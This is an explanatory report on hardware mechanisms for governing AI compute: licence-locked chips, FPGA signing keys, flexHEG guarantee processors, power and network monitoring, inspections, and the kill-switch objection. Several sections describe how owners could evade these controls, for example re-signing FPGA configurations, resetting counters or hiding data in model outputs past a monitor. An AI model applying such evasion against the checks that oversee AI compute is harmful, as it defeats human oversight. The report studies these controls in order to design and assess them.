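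O'Gara and colleagues reproduce RAND's list of things a licensing scheme could meter and the work each would reveal. Counts of high-precision arithmetic indicate accurate matrix multiplication. Traffic between chips indicates training or inference spread across many of them, and traffic to memory indicates the movement of weights and training data. The throttle could also restrict just one of these, so a regulator could in principle limit a chip's links to other chips, which matter most for large training runs, without limiting its arithmetic.

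RAND's fallback to 1% of normal performance would have left the smuggler in Malaysia who ordered 2,400 chips with the computing power of 24. The fallback is milder than secure boot, where a chip with the wrong firmware doesn't start at all, or Petrie's firmware design, where an unlicensed chip stops computing until it gets a new licence. A chip running at 1% could presumably still run diagnostics, and an honest owner whose licence arrived late would have a very slow machine instead of one that doesn't work.

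The RAND and CNAS proposals are similar enough that the blogger struct (2024) treats them as one solution and calls it conceptually very close to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that stops buyers from copying films and games. Under both DRM and the chip proposals, the seller supplies a product with a lock meant to restrict its owner.

The usual commercial precedent for offline licensing is Intel On Demand. According to TechSpot, the functions that customers could pay to unlock on Intel's server processors included circuits for balancing load between cores, moving data, encryption and compression. Offline licensing would lock the chip's main function instead of a few extras, and the licence would expire and need replacing.

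The precedent has also ended. Intel archived the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025, and TechSpot reports that the company no longer plans to support the project. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the scheme covered Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors but not the Xeon 6 that followed. HotHardware thinks Intel dropped it because customers disliked it. That reason has no bearing on whether the lock was secure, but it suggests that chip makers will not add licensing for their own commercial reasons, so a regulator would have to require it or pay for it.

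### What has happened to the proposals since

In April 2024, Petrie turned the outlines into a specific firmware design. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. He thought his design would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put into some GPUs in 2021, because the firmware wouldn't need to distinguish between kinds of work.

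The design depends on a small amount of secure memory, because a chip has to remember which licences it has already used, even when the power is off. The safest place for this record is in one-way fuses like those that store the minimum firmware version, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses can accept only 100 licences, so each would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. A smuggler could keep using the chip for up to 18 days after being cut off from new licences.

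Petrie's alternative, the random-number method he later used in his embedded off-switches, needs no memory of past licences, but the owner has to contact the regulator after every restart. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that the old ones have been used before issuing more.

O'Gara and colleagues, who drew on an August 2024 workshop, say it is an open research question how well existing secure boot technology can protect licences. They also note that users can control and reset the performance counters on today's chips. Up-to-date, correctly signed firmware could therefore enforce a limit using a count that the owner has reset to zero. A firmware limit needs meters that the owner can't reset, so it may need new hardware.

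The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, focuses on chips' location instead of licensing. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, its mechanisms may also include export certificates and software-based authentication, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* is closer to the 2024 proposals. It would make export permission depend on certified hardware security, with a delay for mechanisms that still need years of research. Exporters would report regularly on whether their chips still met the terms.

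### Who holds the key

All these proposals assume that whoever signs the files wants the limit to work. This is plausible for GPUs, because the vendor signs the firmware and a government can pressure the vendor. On an FPGA, the signing key usually belongs to the buyer or to the company that built the FPGA into a larger product.

The manufacturers' manuals describe signing keys as belonging to the device's owner. Altera writes that the key in the fuses "identifies the device owner", and that authentication verifies that a configuration comes from that owner and hasn't changed since it was created. AMD's packaging tool takes the user's own key files as input. Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features* says that users can sign different parts of a system with different keys and can revoke them.

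This arrangement makes sense because the vendors are trying to protect the chip's owner. *Security*, Frost's brief on Altera's Agilex 5 family, lists as threats contract manufacturers who might copy a customer's design or build extra units, remote attackers, and thieves of intellectual property. The owner is the victim in each case. Owners buy these chips to load their own circuits, so they have to be able to approve them.

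Suppose a company buys FPGAs and loads them with a configuration that contains an AI circuit, a meter and a licence check. Its engineers then produce a second configuration without the meter or the licence check, and sign it with the company's key. The hash matches, the signature is genuine, the key is the one in the fuses and the version is the newest. The chip therefore loads the file, with every part of the security system working as designed.

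The result would be different if a manufacturer of accelerator cards programmed its own key into each FPGA's fuses before selling the cards. Customers could then load only the manufacturer's configurations, and the card would behave much like a GPU with signed firmware, assuming that buyers could not defeat the signature check. Existing hardware could therefore enforce a binding limit on an FPGA sold in a finished product, but not on the same FPGA sold as a blank part. A regulator would have to make sure that the manufacturer kept the key to itself. Altera advertises "ownership transfer" to another party as a feature of its chips.

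A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the file does what a regulator wants. Frost adds that authentication also covers a configuration's "validity", but this means only that the chip can reject a file that is no longer valid. Nvidia's signature on GPU firmware likewise proves that Nvidia released it, and a limit holds only if Nvidia put a working one in every release that the chip still accepts. A regulator has to audit one company's releases for a GPU, but for FPGAs it would have to audit the work of every customer who holds a key.

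### If the vendor signed everything

Regulators could take the key away from the owner and have the chip load only configurations signed by AMD or Altera. Some of the hardware for handling two parties' signatures on one chip already exists. Intel's *AN 933* (2020) describes separate sets of cancellation fuses for the vendor's signatures and the owner's, and on the Agilex 7 an owner can add a signature to the vendor's own firmware. A regulator would instead want the vendor to add its signature to the owner's configuration.

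The customers would lose a great deal. Engineers may load many versions of a circuit while they are getting it to work, and they would have to send each one to the vendor first. They would also have to show the vendor their designs, even though AMD and Altera sell encryption so that customers can keep them secret. Most of these customers have nothing to do with AI. Frost's examples of markets are industry, broadcasting and communications as well as data centres. A rule could be limited to the largest FPGAs, but their buyers would still be paying for a reprogrammable chip and getting something closer to a fixed one with occasional updates.

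Unless the vendor examined each file before signing it, its signature would certify only that a customer had submitted the file. Whether anyone can tell what a configuration does by examining it is a hard question. The vendor's private key would also become far more valuable, since it would unlock every customer's chips.

A more modest option is to leave the owners' keys in place and put the limit in the vendor's firmware. On Altera's chips, the vendor-signed SDM firmware controls every load, and Altera's design software automatically includes a copy in each configuration file. In principle, that firmware could block any configuration, whoever had signed it, unless the chip held a current licence. The SDM also keeps working after the load. Frost describes how it can lock the chip or wipe its configuration when it detects tampering, so it could perhaps do the same when a licence expired. Altera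 wouldn't need to see anyone's design. This would come close to the CNAS security module, but for a chip whose circuit the owner chooses.

Such a limit would be cruder than one on a GPU, because the SDM could measure how long the chip had been running but couldn't count arithmetic operations in a circuit the owner had designed. The licence would therefore have to limit running time. Outsiders would also have trouble judging how well the limit would hold, because Altera releases its main guide to security methods only under a non-disclosure agreement, as AMD does with the Versal security manual.

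Chips already in use pose a further problem, which Petrie also encountered with GPUs. Intel's note describes rollback protection as a way for customers to control which versions of the vendor's firmware their FPGAs accept. Altera could sign new firmware that includes a licence check, but the owner would decide whether the chip still accepted the old firmware, which has no check.

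## The view that programmable logic can make enforcement more trustworthy

Reprogrammable hardware can also help the enforcer. A usage limit needs a component that checks whether the rules are being followed, and the manufacturer, the buyer and several governments may all have to rely on that component without trusting whoever made it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that they might all find an FPGA easier to check than an ordinary chip.

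The suggestion is part of their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the concept, and ARIA, a British government research funder, paid them to develop it.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

flexHEG adds two parts to an AI accelerator. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the accelerator and the outside world, which can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. The secure enclosure is a sealed container around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, present the combination as a stand-in for the neutral inspector that rival states would struggle to agree on. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that training a model took fewer than some number of operations, without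 revealing the exact number. It could also enforce a rule, for example by blocking a training run that exceeds a cap.

If each guarantee processor kept a single running total of operations, it could count the same work twice when accelerators exchange results. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to accelerator B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. A's processor would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the true total is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne would therefore have each processor keep a separate count for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data, and send the whole list with the data. For a million accelerators, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

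The guarantee processor can also recompute a random sample of the accelerator's results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU. If each piece of work had a 1 in 192 chance of being rechecked, an accelerator that misreported 600 pieces would have about a 96% chance of being caught.

The enclosure has sensors that detect a breach and wipe the device's secret keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also disable the accelerator permanently. Petrie and colleagues want the sensors and the wiping mechanism to be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

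### Rules that several parties control

The guarantee processor's rules can change after sale, but only if enough of the parties on a fixed list sign the change. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, the device counts the valid signatures from different parties on the list and accepts the update once there are *k* of them, out of *n* parties in total. With five parties, the choice of *k* has these effects:

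| Signatures required | Stolen keys needed to force an update through | Refusals needed to block an update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A high *k* protects owners from a government that wants to impose its own rules, but it also makes security flaws harder to fix. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes different thresholds for different decisions. All the approvers, probably major states or blocs, would have to sign a new rule. Each version would expire after about three months, and the chip would stop working until its owner installed a current one. A majority could extend the existing version, so a single state could veto new rules but couldn't shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

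Requiring signatures from several approvers deals with a weakness of ordinary signed firmware, where a single vendor's key can approve anything. However, an update can also change the list of approvers or the number of signatures needed, so the initial list matters a great deal.

### Why an FPGA might be easier to trust

Petrie and Aarne give three reasons for running some or all of the checking logic on an FPGA. All three appear in one sentence, which cites a 2014 paper on FPGA security by Mal-Sarkar and colleagues.

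The first argument is that the configuration can be published and audited. If the enforcer's logic consists of a counter, a comparison and a signature check, two rival governments could each read the source code, compile it with the same tools, and compare the result with the file on the device. With a fixed chip, they could read the published design too, but they would have to take chips apart to find out whether the factory had followed it. An FPGA doesn't remove that problem entirely, because the factory might have altered the FPGA itself.

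The regular structure of an FPGA should make such alterations easier to find. Most regions of an ordinary processor look different from each other, so an inspector needs the full layout to know what belongs there. On an FPGA, the inspector can compare each logic cell with thousands of supposedly identical cells around it, and a few dozen extra transistors should stand out. Cheaper inspection would also allow larger samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one finished device in 1,000, which gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. If inspectors could afford to test one in 200, the chance would be over 99%.

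The third reason is that giving each device a different configuration could defeat some hardware trojans, which are malicious changes hidden in a chip's circuitry. Many different configurations can do the same job. For example, the lookup table for an AND gate normally stores 0, 0, 0, 1, but it stores 0, 1, 0, 0 if the design software inverts the first input. The software can also put the gate in any of thousands of cells. A trojan that relied on finding a certain part of the enforcement logic in a certain cell would fail on most devices if each had a different configuration.

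Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that an attacker in the supply chain can't anticipate the circuit an FPGA will hold. They note exceptions, such as the fixed positions of the chip's input and output connections. The circuitry that loads the configuration is also an exception, since it is the same for every configuration, and a trojan there could undermine all of them.

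Inspection also has limits. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* mentions trojans that leave a chip's layout unchanged and are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Comparing neighbouring cells would not help much against these. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust. Cankaya and colleagues designed a monitor for a data centre's network connections that uses FPGAs without requiring both sides to trust any one of them, because each side can observe and recheck the output of the other's processors.

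Variants also make auditing harder. If every device has a different file, the approvers have to sign each one, and auditors need evidence that all the files came from the same source code. Approvers might, for instance, sign a hundred variants and let each owner pick one.

Speed is another constraint. Cankaya and colleagues write that commercial FPGA network devices handle 10 to 400 gigabits per second. An H100 can exchange 7,200 gigabits per second with neighbouring GPUs, 18 times the top of that range. An FPGA enforcer would fit more easily on the slower connection to the wider network, or it could read only a sample of the traffic.

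### Owners who compile their own hardware

According to Dalrymple, the owner of a flexHEG device should be able to trust that it won't help anyone violate the confidentiality or integrity of the owner's work. An older argument for user-verifiable hardware starts from the same concern. In 2020, the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang announced Precursor, a pocket-sized device whose main processor is a circuit on an FPGA. The processor's source code is public, so owners can compile it and load their own copy.

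Buyers of a finished chip can't check it the way software users can check a file just before running it. Huang's approach defines much of the hardware in a file, so owners can base their trust on evidence they gather themselves. They still have to trust the FPGA, and Precursor's main circuit needs the FPGA manufacturer's proprietary design software.

A flexHEG owner could use the same approach to check that the guarantee processor contains no hidden surveillance. Precursor protects its owner, so letting the owner load any circuit is a benefit, but the owner of a restricted AI chip may want to remove the restriction. Such owners could compile the published circuit and compare it with the approved file, but the restriction would be worthless if they could load their own version.

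### Using an FPGA to enforce a limit, and limiting an FPGA

These arguments apply to a reprogrammable enforcer beside a fixed accelerator, such as a GPU with an FPGA guarantee processor. The enforcer's circuit is small, rarely changes, and has a function that need not be secret, so publishing it does little harm. The GPU's data paths do not change after manufacture.

When the FPGA is the accelerator, hardly any of this helps. Its customers usually want to keep their circuits secret, so regulators can't expect them to publish their configurations. A regular structure helps an inspector check the silicon, but not predict what a customer will load later. Using equivalent variants protects against a dishonest factory but not against a dishonest owner, which is the concern here.

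A flexHEG guarantee processor could in principle restrain an FPGA accelerator from outside. In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the only path for data into and out of the accelerator, which it can treat as a black box. It could recompute some results and hold back traffic. It could not reliably count the operations in a customer's circuit, though it could estimate them roughly from power use and data traffic.

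### Who locks the enforcer

An FPGA enforcer brings back the problem it is meant to solve, because a buyer who could replace its configuration would choose one that allows everything. The published source code would make that configuration easier to write.

flexHEG's answer is the approval rule combined with the enclosure. The enforcer would load only files with enough approvers' signatures, and the enclosure would stop the owner from interfering with the hardware that checks them. The approval rule seems sound on paper, but something has to apply it before the configuration loads. AMD's and Altera's chips check signatures against keys that usually belong to a single owner, so a three-of-five rule would probably need special firmware or a small fixed processor next to the fabric. Either way, the enforcer would still depend on some logic that the owner can't change.

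The enclosure is the weaker part. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the top rating for physical security under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures. They don't know how much it would cost to defeat each one, and an attacker who had to spend heavily on each device might struggle to open thousands. An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, among the problems that need more research.

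Cankaya and colleagues point out that military networks and financial markets already rely on FPGAs in adversarial settings. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, for example, uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to record trading traffic. But the exchange runs its own devices, and the traders it monitors can't take them apart. An enforcer attached to an exported GPU would have only its enclosure to protect it.

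### What has been built

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of a complete flexHEG device. The prototype that measures an accelerator's power draw tests only one source of information for a guarantee processor. The most detailed recent results for an FPGA enforcer are in *WADJET*. El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that lets an accelerator start a job only if a separate authority has approved it.

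The authority encrypts the complete list of settings for a job, including the matrix sizes, and adds a sequence number and a code that reveals any alteration. The gate holds everything back until it has verified the whole list. It then checks that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before and records the number, so each approval works only once. Finally, the gate starts the job itself.

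El-Hadedy ran a small language model on the system 100 times, and the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs. It released none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. The gate used about 7% of the chip's lookup tables. With the gate, starting a job took about 13 microseconds instead of 3, and the gate accounted for 0.5% to 1.4% of each job's running time. These timings exclude the time the authority needs to approve a job and deliver the approval.

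The experiment also gives some support to the claim that a small circuit is easy to audit. El-Hadedy proved 33 properties of the gate's source code for all possible inputs, including that it never starts a job without a valid approval, and the proof took about 15 seconds. When El-Hadedy deliberately introduced twelve faults, one at a time, the proof failed each time. However, the proof doesn't cover the compiled circuit, and the design files are not public because they belong to a sponsored project, so outsiders can't yet do the kind of audit that Petrie and Aarne have in mind.

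The authority could also use a gate like this to cap total computation. Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M × N × K multiplications, so the authority could add up the multiplications across jobs and stop approving jobs when the total reached a limit. This would require a great deal of oversight, since one run of El-Hadedy's small model needs 210 approvals and the authority sees the dimensions of every job.

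The gate and the accelerator are both built in the fabric of a single chip, rather than the gate being separate from a fixed accelerator, so anyone who could replace the chip's configuration could remove both. El-Hadedy states that the results depend on untrusted software being unable to reset or reconfigure the fabric, which the gate can't ensure by itself, and leaves physical attacks out of scope.

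Other prototypes put an FPGA in front of a separate accelerator. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) describes an FPGA-based security controller that works with a host computer and four GPUs. El-Hadedy reports that ccAI, a 2025 system that checks all traffic to an unmodified accelerator, slowed the accelerator by 0.05% to 5.67%. Both systems were designed to protect a customer's data from others, but ccAI's results suggest that an FPGA can check an accelerator's traffic without slowing the accelerator much.

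Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a planned FPGA module for GPU servers. The module would start before the host computer, verify the firmware of other components and sign readings of power use. The company plans to have one team build the system and another try to break it over 18 months. One target is to estimate how much computing an H100 does from its power use, to within 10%. The company has not yet reported results.

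## The view that the chip should not carry the burden

All the proposals so far rely on the chip, or a device sealed up with it, to limit what its owner can do. Some researchers would rather check AI computing mainly from outside the hardware, because they doubt that anyone can secure a chip in its owner's possession soon enough. Nvidia and some cybersecurity specialists object to built-in controls even if they work, because whoever operates or steals such a control gains power over every customer's machines.

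The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, distinguishes two ways of governing AI through hardware. One is to control where the chips go, and the other is to change how manufacturers design them. The first requires much less of the chip.

### Checks that don't rely on the chip's own reports

A buyer who loads new firmware may be able to make a chip report a false count of its operations. But the chip still needs electricity to compute, and the results are of little use until they leave the building. New firmware, or a new configuration on an FPGA, can change how much power the chip draws, but it can't make a meter on the building's supply give a false reading.

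Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms by whether they monitor computing, verify claims about it or enforce rules. He rated each as currently deployable, near-term (it needs engineering but no new research), requiring R&D (plausible, but with no working prototype) or speculative. Some of his ratings are:

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | Currently deployable | They omit chips that companies run themselves |
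| Classifying workloads by their resource use | Currently deployable if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection | On its own, it can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable | It takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | A customer can spread work over several providers |
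| Chip registry | Near-term | Secure ways of identifying chips need more research |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | There are no functional prototypes |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Design and replacement take years |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | There is no prototype |

The mechanisms that are ready mostly work from outside the chip. However, Ansari rates on-chip metering as a strong fit for an international treaty and cloud records as a poor one, so he doesn't want to abandon work on the chips. He advises governments to fund the research but not to pass laws that assume it has succeeded. He based the ratings on his own judgement of the published literature, and several of the "deployable" ones assume that nobody is trying to cheat.

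Cloud records are the easiest place to start. Providers already log chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use for billing and fraud detection. Ansari cites work in which Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher who has worked at RAND, and colleagues rate this source "highly feasible". Heim and Janet Egan also proposed that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

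Classifiers that use such records have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but half of their alarms could still be false. If a provider ran 10,000 large jobs, 500 of them AI training, and a classifier were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 475 training jobs and 475 others.

### Checking a rival's data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips over several months. Its coauthors include Gabriel Kulp, who led RAND's work on offline licensing, and Heim. They propose six layers of verification: the chips' own security features, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if states fully implemented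 it, could verify compliance without the others.

They agree that the chip's own features would give the clearest view of what it computes, since every other layer provides only indirect evidence. But they think these features face "severe, unsolved" security problems. One reason is that the same chip does the work and checks it, so making the check more secure can delay the chip's release or slow the chip down, and the manufacturer has a commercial reason to avoid both. Another is that hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

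A separate monitoring device avoids some of these problems. It can be simple, the states can agree on a published design, and they can scan a random sample of devices for hidden spying functions. If a device turns out to be flawed, nobody has to replace the accelerator beside it.

Inspectors could use such devices to account for a data centre's total computing. As an illustration, suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. The operator declares a list of jobs, and the inspectors estimate that those jobs needed 6.5 million chip-hours. If the power readings show that the chips were busy all month, 700,000 chip-hours are missing from the list, equivalent to about 970 chips running continuously. The inspectors' estimate is the weak point, because if the declared jobs really needed 11% more computing, they would account for all the chip-hours.

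The declared list could also be false, so inspectors would rerun random segments of the declared training on chips they supplied and secured, and check whether the results were approximately the same. The state under inspection would control the room around those chips and monitor what left it, so that the inspectors couldn't take its models away. If the work had run on an FPGA, the inspectors would presumably need the configuration file and an FPGA of the same type, as well as the model and the data.

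### What a power meter can show

In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms about AI training. Researchers have since begun to study the signal in more detail. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 adversarial five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, covering seventeen AI models and twenty-five non-AI workloads. The adversarial recordings are a useful addition because earlier classifiers had mostly dealt with cooperative users. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares what an operator declares with the current flowing into an H200. Its data include training hidden in periods when the operator claimed only to be serving a model to users.

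A meter on a whole building gets a much poorer signal than a sensor on one card. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a meter that takes 20 readings a second. The readings combine the AI workload's power use with the building's constant overhead, and the power supplies and storage between the chips and the meter can remove part of the workload's power pattern.

Among outside checks, power monitoring is also the one that reprogrammable chips disrupt most. An FPGA's total energy use is as easy to measure as a GPU's, but its pattern of power use depends on the circuit its owner loaded. Patterns recorded on an H200 are therefore unlikely to identify a workload on an FPGA, and loading a new circuit could change the pattern even if the model stayed the same.

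### Checking what leaves the building

Cankaya and colleagues would put their monitor where a data centre's internal network meets the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device overwrites parts of each message that the operator could use to hide information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule.
2. It computes a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the original data.
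3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. If the operator has altered the data, the hash no longer fits.
4. The facility reruns the declared computation to see whether it produces that data.

If the operator misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would give a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. This is true whether the data centre sent a million records or a trillion, so the work of checking grows much more slowly than the traffic.

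Splitters in the optical fibre give the operator and the inspectors each a copy of the signal. The operator can then confirm that only hashes go to the inspectors, and the inspectors can confirm that the device handles the traffic properly. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to its choice before contributing it.

The scheme catches the results of undeclared work on their way out, but not the work itself. It also depends on the monitored cables being the only way out, which somebody would have to ensure by physically guarding the site. Even then, an operator could hide some information in small variations in a model's output, which Cankaya and colleagues consider the largest remaining gap. Their software simulation of the device runs at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have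 built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

### What outside checks miss

Inspections have already failed at least once, against the smuggler in Malaysia who shipped his 2,400 chips to China.

Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. If a registry listed 100,000 chips in a region and 2,400 of them were missing, a check on 200 random chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspectors have to return, the host country has to let them in, and somebody has to act on what they find.

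The inspectors also have to know that the chip in front of them is the one in the registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that basic serial numbers would not withstand an adversary. It proposes giving each chip a unique secret key, or identifying chips by their tiny physical differences, and rates this as highly feasible within one to three years. It gives tamper-proof chips a medium feasibility rating and a timeline of one to five years. So even outside checks need a small part of the chip that the owner can't rewrite. That part only has to identify the chip, which is a much smaller job than enforcing a licence, and it could be in the fixed logic of an FPGA as well as in a GPU.

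Smaller projects are another gap. Baker and colleagues leave out any project smaller than thousands of chips running for months, to avoid intruding on ordinary users. Ansari worries more about training that is spread over many sites. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and a treaty inspector visiting any one building would have trouble detecting such a project.

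The most basic shortcoming of outside checks is that they don't stop violations. A regulator who finds a forbidden training run in last month's power data is too late to stop it, whereas a working limit on the chip would have interrupted it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want hardware caps together with chip registries, customer checks and limits on production. They compare caps to tax that an employer withholds from wages, and inspections to a tax audit. Most tax systems use both, but withholding works because the employer has little to gain by cheating. An AI developer who owns the chips is both employer and taxpayer in this comparison, so it does stand to gain.

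### Evidence of tampering

Ansari thinks governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. He distinguishes companies trying to avoid licence fees or reporting, well-funded groups outside any government, and states with specialised laboratories. For the first two, he wants evasion to cost more than compliance. For states, he wants any tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

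His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which makes a country that diverts nuclear material risk discovery but doesn't physically stop it. The agency keeps accounts of declared material, visits sites, monitors them remotely, takes environmental samples and uses satellite images. By this standard, a chip's protection could be quite ordinary as long as no one can open and reclose its enclosure without leaving a trace.

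The comparison has limits, several of which Ansari points out. Nuclear material is radioactive, so detectors can find it at a border, but no comparable signal reveals an AI chip. The IAEA also works only with the consent of its member states, and a smuggler who has shipped chips to an undeclared building won't consent to an inspection of the enclosures.

Reprogrammable chips pose a further difficulty because loading a new configuration is a normal function of an FPGA and, unlike opening an enclosure, needn't leave a physical trace. An inspector could find every enclosure intact and still not know which circuits had run since the last visit. Tamper evidence would have to cover configurations as well as enclosures, for instance through a log of every load, kept in memory that the owner can't erase. If the chip writes that log, inspectors are again trusting the chip, though only to keep a record.

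### The backdoor objection

Nvidia's objection would apply even to a limit that worked perfectly. According to Reber, the company's chief security officer, hardwiring a kill switch into a chip would create "a permanent flaw beyond user control". He compares it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. In his view, security comes from layers of safeguards with no single point that can disable the whole system, and a kill switch would be such a point.

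His main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It encrypted voice and data but had built-in access for the government. Luke O'Grady of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recounts that officials repeatedly described it as secure until 1994, when a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw in the government's access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

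O'Grady applies the lesson to location tracking as well as to kill switches. American and allied governments use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might learn where their most sensitive computers are. If the mechanism could also disable the chip, the attacker might shut down hospitals or infrastructure. Chips already in use might keep the flaw after it was fixed in newer models, and security teams already struggle with products that are no longer supported.

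The objection is strongest against a mechanism that receives remote commands, and weaker against some of the designs in earlier sections. Petrie's blocks, for example, accept only licences, so an attacker has no "off" command to send. Someone could still attack the licensing authority, and the chips would stop as their allowances ran out. This would take longer to cause harm than an "off" command, but it could affect the same number of chips.

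### China's questions to Nvidia

The objection was tested in practice in 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged backdoor in the H20, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese data centres to comply with US export rules. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that the regulator summoned the company after the United States had lifted restrictions on the chip. Reber published his post on 5 August, the week after the accusation (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*). The post denied the accusation and urged American policymakers not to require such a backdoor.

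The regulator had a political motive to cast doubt on American chips, so its accusation is poor evidence that the H20 contained built-in controls. It is better evidence that buyers will suspect such controls, since they reacted to a chip whose maker says it has none. Ansari expects states that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would concentrate power in the few countries that produce chips, chiefly the United States. He thinks better engineering can't remove this objection. O'Grady adds that customers may turn to Chinese suppliers.

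### The replies

Supporters first reply that the most likely requirement involves no kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that lobbies for AI safety legislation, describes a check that times a signal to a chip and back to locate the chip to within about 50 miles. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near. The software could not slow the chip or see what it is computing, and companies could add it through an update. The group also notes that the bill it supports disclaims any requirement for mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". O'Grady worries about the next step, because the bill would also have the government study further mechanisms, including ways to modify chips that someone has acquired illicitly.

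The reply on location seems right, but a location check isn't a usage limit. CAIS Action Fund stresses that the chip's owner would control the software, which makes it hard to call the software a backdoor. But an owner with that much control can also switch it off. The check could still serve as a cheaper form of inspection, since a chip that stops responding gives investigators a reason to go and look. For sites with no outside connection, the bill would accept on-site audits instead.

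The group also answers concerns about trade, arguing that if the United States can't tell where its chips end up, it may refuse to sell them to whole regions, which would also push customers towards Chinese suppliers. The group cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024.

A second reply is that outsiders could audit an open design. The Clipper chip's algorithm was secret, whereas supporters of the guarantee processor promise a fully open-source design, as *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* puts it. Publishing the design would address the suspicion of hidden functions, at least for buyers who can check that the chip matches it. But a Chinese data-centre operator who had read every line of the licensing code would still depend on whoever issued the licences.

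Requiring several governments to approve each use of that power, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would reduce the problem. Baker and colleagues also mention a milder arrangement, in which a country's own chips approve its licences and a foreign inspector can see how many they approve but cannot refuse any. This gives up enforcement to make the scheme acceptable, and leaves something close to the outside checks that the first camp prefers.

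### What updates change

Both sides of the backdoor argument rely on updates. Instead of built-in controls, Reber proposes "timely patching" with the user's knowledge and consent, which requires a chip that can change after sale. Supporters of usage limits also need such a chip, because otherwise a flaw in the limit would be the kind of permanent flaw he warns about. On an FPGA, the extreme case, an update can replace a faulty circuit as well as faulty code, so a licence checker in programmable logic could at least be repaired.

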